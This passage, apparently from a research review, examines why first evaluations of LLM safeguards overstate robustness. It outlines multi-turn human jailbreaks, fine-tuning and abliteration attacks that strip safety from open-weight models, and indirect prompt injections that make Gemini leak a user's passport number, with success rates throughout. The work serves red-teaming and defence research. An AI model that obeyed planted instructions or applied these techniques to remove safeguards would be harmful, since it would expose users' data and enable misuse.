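A month later, a team mostly from Scale AI tested circuit breakers with text alone in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). The team hired experienced human attackers to hold whole conversations with the model through an ordinary chat window. The attackers could choose among three settings for the randomness of its answers, but could not see the model's internals or write the beginning of its reply.

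The team used 240 HarmBench requests to test four defences built on Llama 3 8B (circuit breakers, Cygnet and two other training methods). For each request, one person had up to 30 minutes to attempt a jailbreak. If that person only partly succeeded, a second started afresh. A reviewer checked each full success, and if they rejected it, a third person tried. GPT-4o made a final check, so one person's error was unlikely to count as a jailbreak.

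People succeeded against Cygnet on 70.4% of requests. For the other three defences, Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks and counted a request as broken if any of them succeeded. People still did better, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. They also had more success against Cygnet than against plain circuit breakers, although Cygnet had the better scores against automated attacks.

The study compared human attackers, who could send several messages, with automated attacks, which could not, so it changed two things at once. About 92% of the successful HarmBench conversations took more than one message, which suggests that the extra messages mattered. But people might also have succeeded with one message if the rules had required it. The budgets differed too, and Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the human and automated success rates.

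This result refutes the broad claim in the abstract of the circuit breakers paper, which isn't limited to single-turn conversations. It narrows the claim in the paper's conclusion, which covers only those conversations. Nasr and colleagues later reached a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers, which is further evidence against the broad claim.

Li and colleagues published 537 successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, as a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, after removing sensitive material. Developers can use it to look for weaknesses with little effort, but it is only a static test of any defence built afterwards, because its prompts do not adapt to that defence.

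### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and continue the training, which is called fine-tuning. Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the weights slightly using a small batch of examples, and a few steps on harmful examples can remove ordinary safety training. The developer cannot add a filter to copies that people have downloaded, or withdraw them, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights.

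Circuit breakers do not survive fine-tuning, though Zou and colleagues did not claim that they would. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) put several protected models through five fine-tuning attacks and then tried jailbreaks from HarmBench. The average attack success rate was 84.8% with circuit breakers, compared with 72.5% for Llama 3 with only its ordinary safety training. This narrows the claim for circuit breakers, and six of their inventors co-wrote the paper that reported it.

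Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method called TAR, short for tampering attack resistance. Its main purpose is to stop a model from giving out knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The training has two stages. The first pushes the model's representations of hazardous text towards random noise. The second repeats the following cycle 750 times:

1. Fine-tune the model on hazardous text for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would.
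2. Measure how well the attack worked at several points along the way.
3. Go back to the weights from before the attack, and adjust them so that the same attack would work less well.

In symbols, the second stage looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L₂(θ).

attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over such attacks. L₁ is low when the attacked model remains as uncertain as possible about the next word of a hazardous text. L₂ is low when the model handles harmless text as it did before, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts.

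The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. After trying 28 attacks, they first claimed that TAR resists attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The protection also lowered accuracy on harmless subjects by about 11 percentage points on average.

RepNoise, which Rosati and colleagues published the same year, also pushes representations of harmful text towards noise, but is designed to keep a model refusing harmful questions. They reported that the model still refused over 90% of test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They assumed that the attacker would only fine-tune the model, and acknowledged that very large adjustments to the model at each training step could break the defence.

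### Small changes to the attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested both methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first released in December 2024. They kept to the original threat models, used the models the inventors had published, and checked their implementations with the inventors.

| What they changed | Result for RepNoise | Result for TAR (biosecurity) |
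|---|---|---|
| Ran the original attacks five times, with the training examples in different orders | At two of three learning rates, the worst run was about as harmful as the undefended model | The best run scored above 60% for each of three attacks |
| Used a standard fine-tuning program | As vulnerable as the undefended model | Attacks generally succeeded more reliably |
| Began with smaller steps and reduced them gradually at the end | – | The attack consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy |
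| Put the test questions in chat format and read the whole answer | – | The first published model scored above 45% without any fine-tuning |

The first row is the most striking because the attacks were almost the same as the original ones. The published RepNoise code always presented the training examples in the same order, so repeating the test would have given the same result each time. The original TAR paper reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45%. Qi and colleagues could reproduce these figures, which fell within the range of their five runs. The reported results were real, but an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result.

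While studying why TAR worked, Qi and colleagues noticed that the first few steps of a standard attack produced enormous adjustments, which seemed to damage the model so badly that it could not easily relearn anything. Smaller initial steps avoided the damage, as they had expected. Training schedules that start with small steps are common, so an attacker might well use one without knowing anything about TAR.

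The original results had also shown that TAR largely failed against LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of extra weights. But LoRA accounted for only two of the 28 attacks, and the headline figure was an average over all of them. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% and two restored it to 70%, the average would be about 28%, which looks like success even though an attacker would choose one of the two that worked.

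Because these attacks stayed within the stated threat models, they refute the original durability claims for both methods, but they do not show that the methods are useless. Some of the original attacks on TAR still failed in some runs, so TAR may slow down a careless attacker. Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may make attacks harder in some cases, and argue that developers should then claim only that.

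### The reply from TAR's inventors

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted most of the criticism and traced part of it to two mistakes of their own. One was that the training examples meant to preserve the model's harmless abilities contained a lot of hazardous material, which explains why the first model did so much better when the questions were in chat format. Tamirisa and colleagues announced the problem and released a retrained model in October 2024, before Qi and colleagues published. The new model no longer has this weakness, so that finding is obsolete. Qi and colleagues also tested the new model and found that it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

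The other mistake concerned the order of the training examples. A bug in a widely used software library had replaced the random orders the team requested with default ones, so their test attacks presented the examples in orders already used in TAR's training. When Tamirisa and colleagues fixed this, they also found that the results of 1,000-step attacks varied from run to run, but the protection held consistently for 500 steps in nearly all tests. They now report averages over three runs of each attack, and in their revised abstract they claim resistance to "hundreds" of steps instead of thousands.

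TAR's revised results are still much better than those of the alternatives. After 26 attacks, accuracy on the biosecurity questions averaged 35.2% with TAR, between 61% and 66% with four other methods, and 70.5% with no defense. These are averages, and the team acknowledges that TAR's resistance to LoRA and to some unusual step sizes varies.

The team also describes an attack that broke an earlier version of TAR, raising accuracy to 58.7% by training first on harmless text and then on hazardous text. When they added a short version of this attack to TAR's own training, the figure fell to 29.7%. They take this as evidence that developers can patch such weaknesses. The result also suggests that TAR protects best against attacks its developers thought to include, which is a serious limitation once the weights are public and nobody can patch them.

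Qi and colleagues' accuracy figures come from 1,000-step attacks, so they do not directly test the narrower 500-step claim. Outsiders have neither refuted nor confirmed that claim. Even if it is true, it may not deter many people, since another 500 steps on a model of this size takes little compute.

### Whether the knowledge was gone

Both RepNoise and TAR begin by trying to remove knowledge from the model, which researchers call unlearning. An attacker has to supply the knowledge again if it is gone, but only has to bring it out if the model still has it and fails to express it. Researchers cannot tell which is the case from a low score on a test like WMDP.

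Qi and colleagues tested whether the safeguards had removed harmful knowledge by fine-tuning the protected models on data that did not contain it. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's harmful question-answering. For TAR, they used the text that its developers had chosen as safe to keep, and the model recovered most of its accuracy on the biosecurity questions. Neither dataset was supposed to contain the missing knowledge, so most of it had probably remained in the weights.

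Li and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion without changing any weights. They tested a model treated with RMU, another unlearning method that scrambles representations of hazardous topics. They turned 43 WMDP questions on biosecurity into open-ended questions, and their human attackers spent 240 hours trying to get correct answers. The attackers' success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. The attackers had no technical training in biosecurity, so they were probably not supplying the answers themselves.

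These studies refute the claim that the methods remove the knowledge, at least for the models tested. Suppressed knowledge may still be harder to extract. Li and colleagues' attackers succeeded less often on the biosecurity questions than on HarmBench, despite having more time. But the two tests used different questions and grading, so the gap does not measure how much protection RMU gives.

### Attacks that need no retraining

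If the harmful knowledge is still there, an attacker may not need to fine-tune the model at all. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM, a newer method that makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. They used two cheap, well-known attacks. One, called abliteration, edits the weights to weaken the internal signal associated with refusing. The other, prefilling, writes the first words of the model's answer for it. Abliteration was much the stronger of the two on Llama 3.1 8B:

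| Test set | Ordinary safety training | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

Each cell gives the ASR without an attack, then the ASR with abliteration. TAR resisted much better than SEAM, but its last figure is doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, Kuo and colleagues give 77% for what appears to be the same test, and 68% where the table above has 62%. TAR's 29% without any attack is also odd, since the model with only ordinary safety training complied 7% of the time, but it is consistent with Qi and colleagues' observation that TAR made a model answer some harmful requests it had previously refused.

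The high figures also depend on the number of attempts. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the attack on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. When they used a single version, selected beforehand using separate requests, abliteration still succeeded against SEAM 84% of the time on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench. With ten versions, the rate was at least 90% on both. Trying ten versions takes little effort, so needing several attempts is not a strong objection to the finding about SEAM.

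It is less clear whether this refutes TAR's claim or narrows it. In their formal threat model, Tamirisa and colleagues allow any attack that changes the weights within a limited computing budget, which includes abliteration, but later in the paper they say they consider only fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own version of TAR to refuse harmful requests. Refusal was the weaker of TAR's two uses even in the original paper, where TAR lowered the attack success rate after fine-tuning only from 72.5% to 63.9%. The new results narrow TAR's claim about refusals and do not test its claim about weapons knowledge.

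Others now argue that the field has been testing too narrow a range of attacks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, which examines three open-weight models, argues, as Kuo and colleagues do, that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or representations with far fewer resources than retraining requires. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", because researchers each choose their own attacks, threat models and measures. It provides a common set of nine attacks and applies them to 21 open-weight models. *TamperTest* measures safety throughout fine-tuning as well as before and after. This should make it easier to see when a safeguard fails, which is the evidence needed to support a claim such as "robust for 500 steps".

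*Deep Ignorance* (2025) takes a different approach, filtering hazardous material out of the data used for the first stage of training. This avoids the main problem with unlearning, since a model cannot reveal what it never learned, but an attacker can still try to teach it the missing material. According to the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in that study probably cost about $200. The post's author adds that the models were small, and knew of no rigorous study of how the cost of breaking such safeguards changes with model size.

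## Why do first evaluations miss attacks that others later find?

TAR's developers tried 28 attacks before publishing, but outsiders got past the defence by making small changes to those attacks. Most failed claims have several of eight common causes, and they rarely involve misreported results. Testers reuse old attacks, do not tune attacks to the defence, run searches that fail for technical reasons, assume too narrow a threat model, allow too few attempts, or draw test cases from the same material used to build the defence. Developers may also lack the time, skill or motive to break their own work, and attackers improve after publication.

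### Old attacks

An attack optimised against one model exploits that model's particular weaknesses, so it tends to succeed less often on other models. A developer who tests a new model with attacks optimised against an older one will therefore probably see a lower success rate, even if the new model is no more robust.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, measured how misleading a first evaluation can be for Google's own model. In their tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar entry in which an attacker has planted instructions. The attack succeeds if Gemini passes on private data, such as the user's passport number. The attacker has to write one text that works across 500 unseen conversations.

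Google had trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore planted instructions. The team first tested it with 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against the previous model, Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The team then optimised new attacks against Gemini 2.5, and the best of these succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar test. The team says that without the new attacks it would have overestimated the model's robustness.

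The 18% comes from 1,799 prompts covering five tools and three kinds of private data, while the 94.6% is for one tool and one kind of data. In the email test, the best new attack succeeded 53.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5 was therefore more robust than its predecessor in some settings, but much less so than the old attacks suggested.

Attacks written by people go out of date too. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, attacks collected in a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The Google DeepMind team behind the paper then broke 34 of 100 new scenarios on Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model it tested.

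### Attacks that ignore the defence

An attacker who knows how a defence works can look for a way round it. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences for Gemini 2.0 in the calendar setting, using three automated search methods. They first optimised attacks against the unprotected model and replayed them with each defence switched on. Then they ran the searches again with each defence on. The table gives the highest ASR that any of the methods reached.

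| Defence | How it works | Replayed attacks | Tuned attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Shows the model examples of attacks | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text and tells the model to distrust it | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the untrusted text, not to reveal private data | 5.8% | 10.8% |
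| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that looks unlike normal language | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Asks the same model whether an attack took place | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Asks another model whether the response obeys the untrusted text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | Asks another model whether the response fits the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Tuning made a large difference to in-context learning, paraphrasing and self-reflection. For Spotlighting, tuning raised the ASR of one search method from 18.0% to 82.4%, but a replayed attack from another method had already reached 75.2%. A team that tried only the first method, without tuning, would have badly overrated Spotlighting, and also trying the replayed attack would have corrected most of the error.

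Other defences fail only against attacks tuned to them. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a three-stage test that starts with a standard attack and ends with a language model rewriting the attack over ten rounds to adapt it to the defence. Attacks on one of the tested defences, a sanitiser, had a noticeable success rate only in the last stage.

The Warning and the user-instruction classifier did well in both of Google's tests, so tuned attacks do not always break a defence. However, the Warning could be hard to use in a real product because people sometimes want an assistant to share their private data with someone they trust.

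### Searches that fail for technical reasons

In two rows of the table, those for the perplexity filter and the retrieved-data classifier, tuned attacks succeeded less often than replayed ones. The same happened in 8 of the 24 combinations of defence and search method. An attacker can always replay an old attack, so the worst-case success rate cannot be lower than the replayed figure. A developer who ran only the tuned attacks on the retrieved-data classifier would have published a success rate of 14.8%, when the worst-case rate is at least 68.2%.

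Shi and colleagues suspect that these defences gave the searches a poor signal. An automated search improves by building on the failed attempts that came closest to succeeding, but these are hard to identify in prompt injection. Gemini often called the right tool but sent "PLACEHOLDER" instead of the passport number, and it was unclear whether the attack that produced such a response was worth developing. The team also tried scoring attempts by the probability the model gave to the forbidden action, but this score did not reliably predict success. A defence can make the signal worse without making the model safer, just as some of the image defences broken in 2018 disrupted gradients.

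The same problem may affect the evidence for PromptArmor, a defence that asks a language model to find and delete planted instructions. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, reported an ASR of 0.00% under the four standard attacks in AgentDojo, compared with 54.5% for the undefended agent. They also ran an automated attack tool against the protected agent, and the five best attacks it found had a combined ASR of 0.34%. But those five attacks succeeded only 37.0% of the time against an agent without PromptArmor, whereas attacks that the tool had developed against the undefended agent succeeded 70.5% of the time.

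The 0.34% attack success rate may be low because almost every attempt against PromptArmor failed, which left the attack tool with little to learn from. It may also be low because attacks have to be subtle to get past PromptArmor, and subtle attacks are less persuasive. The second explanation would count in PromptArmor's favour. The experiment does not show which is right, so the result is weaker evidence than the paper's claim of robustness against "strong adaptive attacks" suggests.

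Sometimes a first evaluation misses an attack because of a software bug. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and some attacks search directly for harmful sequences of tokens. A few of these sequences cannot arise from any text a user could type, so an attack that relies on them fails in practice. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for jailbreak research, checks for such sequences more thoroughly than earlier software. This check and related fixes raised the success rate of one well-known attack by up to 28% on some models, with no change to the model, the requests or the attack. Poorly chosen settings can have a larger effect, as Schwinn and Geisler found when they replaced the optimiser in the attack on circuit breakers.

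Bugs can also make a model look weaker than it is. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026), one attack's success rate fell from 56.5% to 40.0% after the researchers corrected the template that formats conversations for the model. But bugs that make a model look stronger may be more likely to reach publication, because someone who has invented a defence and sees a very low attack success rate has little reason to look for a bug.

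### Threat models that are too narrow

A test covers only the situations its designers thought to include, and attackers can choose others. For example, circuit breakers did well against single-message attacks but not against people who could send several messages.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work. Their attacks try to cause one extra action in a single step, whereas a real attacker might chain several actions. Their tests also mostly use text, although Gemini accepts images, audio and video. The researchers think the Warning and the classifiers probably fit this simple setting too closely and may do worse against more complex attacks.

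Small differences in what the attacker can see can also change the result. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show this reasoning to the user. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 73% of attacks when the attacker could not see its reasoning and 61% when the attacker could. Against the same attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 100% with its reasoning hidden and 92% with it visible. A developer who tested Argon only with hidden reasoning would have reported that it resisted every attack.

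First evaluations may also miss attacks because they test in only one language. The size of this gap is harder to estimate, because the measured success of translating requests into languages such as Zulu depends heavily on the judge used to score the responses. Nguyen and colleagues also tested that attack on only three small models. More capable models may answer better in those languages, which would make the attack more useful.

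### Too few attempts

A test that allows one attempt per task may find an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% for a system that a patient attacker will almost certainly break. If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 100 attempts and 99.3% after 500.

But a 1% average does not always lead to this result, because some tasks may be harder than others. Suppose attacks never succeed on half of the tasks and succeed 2% of the time on the other half. The average is still 1%, but the ASR cannot exceed 50%, however many attempts are made. In general, if an attempt on task i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the expected ASR after N attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N over all tasks.

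| Attempts per task | Every task at 1% | Half at 2%, half immune | One in ten at 10%, the rest immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.4% | 10.0% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 50.0% | 10.0% |

After ten attempts, the first two systems are almost impossible to tell apart, but one eventually fails on nearly every task and the other on half. The average alone doesn't determine the later rows. Assuming that all tasks are equally hard gives the highest total consistent with a given average, so it usually overstates the risk.

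Measuring each task separately avoids that mistake, but a tester who makes too few attempts might record a vulnerable task as immune. If attacks on a task succeed 0.5% of the time, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts will all fail. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.3%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, show that this error is large in practice. For 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, they used 100 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests to predict the ASR after 1,000 attempts. Predictions based on each request's observed success rate were wrong by 12 percentage points on average, and nearly always too low. In one case the prediction was 77% and the true figure was 93%.

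They got much better predictions by assuming that the success probabilities follow a smooth curve called a Beta distribution, which allows for requests that are very hard but not immune. This leads to a simple approximation:

share unbroken after N attempts ≈ share unbroken after n attempts × (n/N)^α.

The number α comes from the data, and a larger α means that the share of unbroken requests falls faster as attempts increase. For example, if 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% should be unbroken after 1,000. This method reduced the average error to 1.7 points.

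Which attack succeeds most often can also depend on the number of attempts. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals did worse than a trained attack model with one attempt per request, but overtook it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, its attack success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the trained model. A developer who compared the two using single attempts would have prioritized the attack that is weaker when more attempts are allowed.

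Even the improved forecasts have limits. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied a version of the method to a stronger attack on a Llama model. The attack's success rate was 49.9% with one attempt and 95.0% with 100. The Beta curve fitted badly because most requests either succeeded almost every time or rarely did. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which used about 10,000 attempts, found that the success rate does not follow one fixed law as the number of attempts grows. When that number is large, the result depends on the few hardest requests in the test set, so a different set could give a different forecast.

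### Attackers who learn during a campaign

The calculations above assume that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. A real attacker learns from failures, and two studies from 2026 show how this affects a short test.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* describes campaigns of up to 500 rounds against a chatbot whose instructions contained three secrets. In each round, the attacking model sent ten messages, studied the replies and built on the most promising messages. After 25 rounds, none of the defences had completely failed. When the campaigns continued, all five defences that relied on instructions to the model or on screening the user's messages leaked nearly everything. The first failed at round 39 and the last at round 277.

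The failures were also sudden. The defence that lasted longest repeats the security rules at both ends of the prompt. Its worst leak scored 0.05 in the short test and 0.95 in the long one, on a scale from 0 (no leak) to 1 (full disclosure), so a tester who stopped early would have had little warning.

Combining the defences helped more than the headline result suggests. With every defence except the output filter running, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored 0.10, too low to include even one secret. The company behind the study sells security testing, so it has an interest in showing that short tests are inadequate, but the pattern fits other groups' results.

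*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* tests a more organised attacker. Eight teams of two AI agents search for an attack at the same time, and each agent gets 20 attempts. The agents can read each other's best results and post notes on a shared board. They try to make the target model call a tool unrelated to the user's request, such as one that records someone's blood pressure while the model is booking a tutoring session.

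Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of seven models, resisted 87% of attacks when the agents had 150 attempts in total and 66% when they had the maximum of 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate fell from 34% to 10%, and three open-weight models resisted 5% or less even at 150 attempts.

Argon's resistance fell from 87% after 150 attempts to 66% after 320, and the extra attempts alone probably don't explain the drop. If all attempts had been independent and equally good, resistance after 320 would have been at least 74%, however much the scenarios varied in difficulty. The lower result suggests that the agents' later attempts were better than their earlier ones, though with only 100 scenarios, some of the gap could be chance.

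These figures are for the models alone, because the team switched off the extra protections that Google puts around Gemini. The team also chose mostly harmless goals, which were less suspicious than a request to steal money would be.

### Defence and test from the same material

A defence can learn the features of its training examples without learning to resist attacks in general. If the test contains similar examples, the result will overstate how robust the defence is. Google partly guarded against this by training Gemini 2.5 on attacks that used the email tool but none that used the calendar tool.

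| Search method | Email: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP (a model rewrites promising attacks) | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (one model writes, another advises) | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search (adds random tokens) | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Against TAP, the strongest attack, the training helped a great deal with the email tool, which the model had trained on, but hardly at all with the new calendar tool. A test with only the email tool would therefore have missed the most serious weakness. Against the other two methods, the improvement carried over to the calendar tool, which suggests that the model had not merely memorised its training cases. The calendar tool may also be easier to attack for some unrelated reason, but there is no way to check this with only one tool of each kind.

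All three search methods had also helped produce the training data. Shi and colleagues point out that the model's protection against other methods is therefore unknown.

A subtler form of the problem affects the output filter that let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The filter blocked any answer that contained pieces of the secret instructions word for word. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* counted a leak only when an answer contained a secret, the chatbot's name or a run of instructions word for word, so the filter was built to block almost anything that would have counted as a leak. If the model had spelled out a password letter by letter, the answer could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak.

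The researchers acknowledge that their scoring would miss paraphrased or encoded secrets, so some may have got out undetected. Decoding the answers before scoring them would show whether any did. The result still shows that attackers could not change the filter's rule through their prompts, which is an advantage over defences that depend on the model's judgement.

### Time, skill and incentives

Building a strong attack takes more work than running a standard one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* tested fixed attacks on 420 cases but adaptive attacks on only 40, because running them on the full set would have cost too much. Google's team limited its comparison of eight defences to one scenario for the same reason.

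Shi and colleagues estimate that producing a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10. An attacker needs only one such success, but a researcher has to repeat the search for every defence, model and scenario in the paper.

Researchers often cannot get a strong existing attack to test a defence with, because many teams withhold their attack software in case criminals might use it. The DeepMind team found only one reproducible, open-source adaptive attacker to compare with its own. The inventors of a defence may therefore have to build a new attack themselves, which requires a different skill from building the defence. Some use whatever attack is already available to them. For instance, the tool that tested PromptArmor came from a group that included several of PromptArmor's inventors.

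Narisetty and colleagues have published a plan for testing defences that control an agent's actions. The attacker would know the rules and try to fake the labels that show where data came from and persuade users to approve harmful actions. Finding the time to run a strong test is much harder than describing one, and their own first test covered only a small part of this plan.

The effect of incentives is harder to measure. Researchers who break their own defence have to repair it or give up the paper, so they have a reason to stop testing when the ASR looks low. None of these studies separates the effect of that incentive from a lack of time or skill. Google's report suggests that researchers sometimes publish unfavourable results anyway, since the same team built the attacks and the training and still reported a 94.6% failure rate for its own model. Publishing that figure may have been easier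 because Google adds other protections to the product.

### Attackers who improve after publication

A competent first evaluation can go out of date when stronger attacking models appear. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack within 150 attempts when the attacking agents ran on any of three weaker Gemini models. When the agents ran on Argon, its resistance fell to 87%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same change reduced resistance from between 73% and 77% to 34%. If the team had published its tests of 3.8 Flash before Argon existed, they would have been correct but soon misleading.

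Attackers also learn from experience, but in most evaluations they start each task without knowing what worked on the others. The DeepMind team let the agents record successful strategies and reuse them on later tasks. With Argon as the attacker, the resistance of Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 35% to 5%. Giving the agents a list of strategies prepared in advance against an older model made almost no difference, so the improvement apparently came from learning about this particular target.

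A robustness result from before an attack becomes public can depend partly on how hard the attack was to find. That difficulty no longer protects anyone once a working method is public, because others can start from it.

### Which causes better practice can remove

Reused attacks, generic attacks and technical failures are the easiest problems to deal with. A developer can replay old attacks, tune new ones to the defence and take the higher result for each case. Google's results show that leaving out either the old or the new attacks can hide most of a weakness. Schwinn and Geisler also recommend a sanity check that can expose a faulty test, which is to run an attack with unrealistic advantages.

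Developers can also keep the test separate from the defence, but the attack methods and the scoring have to be separate as well as the examples. Google held back a tool but not a search method, and the output filter blocked leaks using nearly the same rule that its test used to count them.

More attempts and wider threat models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Feng and colleagues could predict results at ten times their budget, but only for attackers who repeat the same method, not for groups of attackers who share what they learn. Each additional language, input type or conversation length multiplies the number of combinations to test, so some will always go untested. Outside testers can bring skills the original team lacks and are less attached to the defence, but they have incentives of their own.

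A first evaluation cannot include attackers who do not exist yet, but careful testing can make later results less surprising. Google's report gave a success rate of 82.4% for tuned attacks on Spotlighting and 18.0% for one replayed method. Five months later, Nasr and colleagues reported that human participants had made 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting. The tests were different, but a reader who had seen the 82.4% figure would have had little to revise, while one who had seen only the 18.0% would have been much more surprised.

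## When is the outside finding itself wrong?

Outsiders who report breaking a defence can overstate their results, as developers can. An attack with a high attack success rate (ASR) is easier to publish, so its inventors have little reason to look for errors that inflate the rate. Many of these errors come from the judge. Jailbreak results are more prone to them than prompt injection results, because a program can often check whether an agent obeyed a planted instruction, such as sending a passport number to a stranger, but deciding whether a long answer would really help a criminal takes judgement.

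### Willing answers with nothing in them

The simplest automated judge searches a response for phrases such as "I cannot help" and counts the jailbreak as a success if it finds none. Other judges are language models trained on labelled responses or given written scoring instructions. Both kinds can score an unhelpful response as a success because it sounds willing. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model gleefully agrees to break its rules but then only repeats the request in fragments. Two judges in use at the time scored this response as a complete success.

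Souly and colleagues wrote their paper in response to a series of jailbreaks with claimed success rates near 100%. One team had reported a 43% attack success rate against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and had published the start of an answer that looked like bomb-making instructions. Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, read the full answers and found them mostly vacuous or incoherent.

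They built a judge, StrongREJECT, that gives credit only for useful content. It asks a language model whether the response refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. After converting each answer to a scale from 0 to 1, it calculates

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Five people then rated 1,361 responses, and the researchers compared each judge's scores with the median human rating.

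| Judge | Average error (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.21 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.15 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 |
| StrongREJECT instructions | +0.01 |

A positive error means that the judge rated jailbreaks as more effective than people did. Positive and negative errors can cancel out, so the average error can be near zero even when individual scores are wrong. On responses that people rated above zero, StrongREJECT's scores were still off by about 0.2 on average.

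Many jailbreaks make the model less capable, which explains part of the exaggeration. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to forbidden requests and gave the results to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. The jailbreaks could not make Dolphin more willing, so any change in its scores reflected its ability to answer. They also applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and gave those to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in ordinary models tended to lower the quality of the answers. This is unsurprising for attacks that disguise a request in an unusual code, because the code makes the task harder.

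Most of the 37 published jailbreaks were much weaker than reported, but some worked, and the models were still easy to jailbreak. The best two used one language model to persuade another or to keep rewording the request. An attacker who chose the best of the 37 for each request would have scored at least 0.95 on all three models tested, though that figure is probably a little too high because choosing the highest of 37 scores also selects for the judge's mistakes.

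### Style, framing and attack text

A response's style can mislead a judge even when the content stays the same. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as judges of which source of text was safer, and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Combining several judges reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as a different output style could raise the share of harmful responses a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Text written to deceive the judge made some judges classify every harmful response as safe.

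Language models used as judges can also miss real breaks. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models sort the same 900 responses into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share classed as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on the judge. Of 900 responses from a second model, the small judge Llama 3.1 8B classed none as compliance, yet it agreed with a stronger reference judge on 78.0% of them. The agreement was high because most responses were refusals, which both judges recognised.

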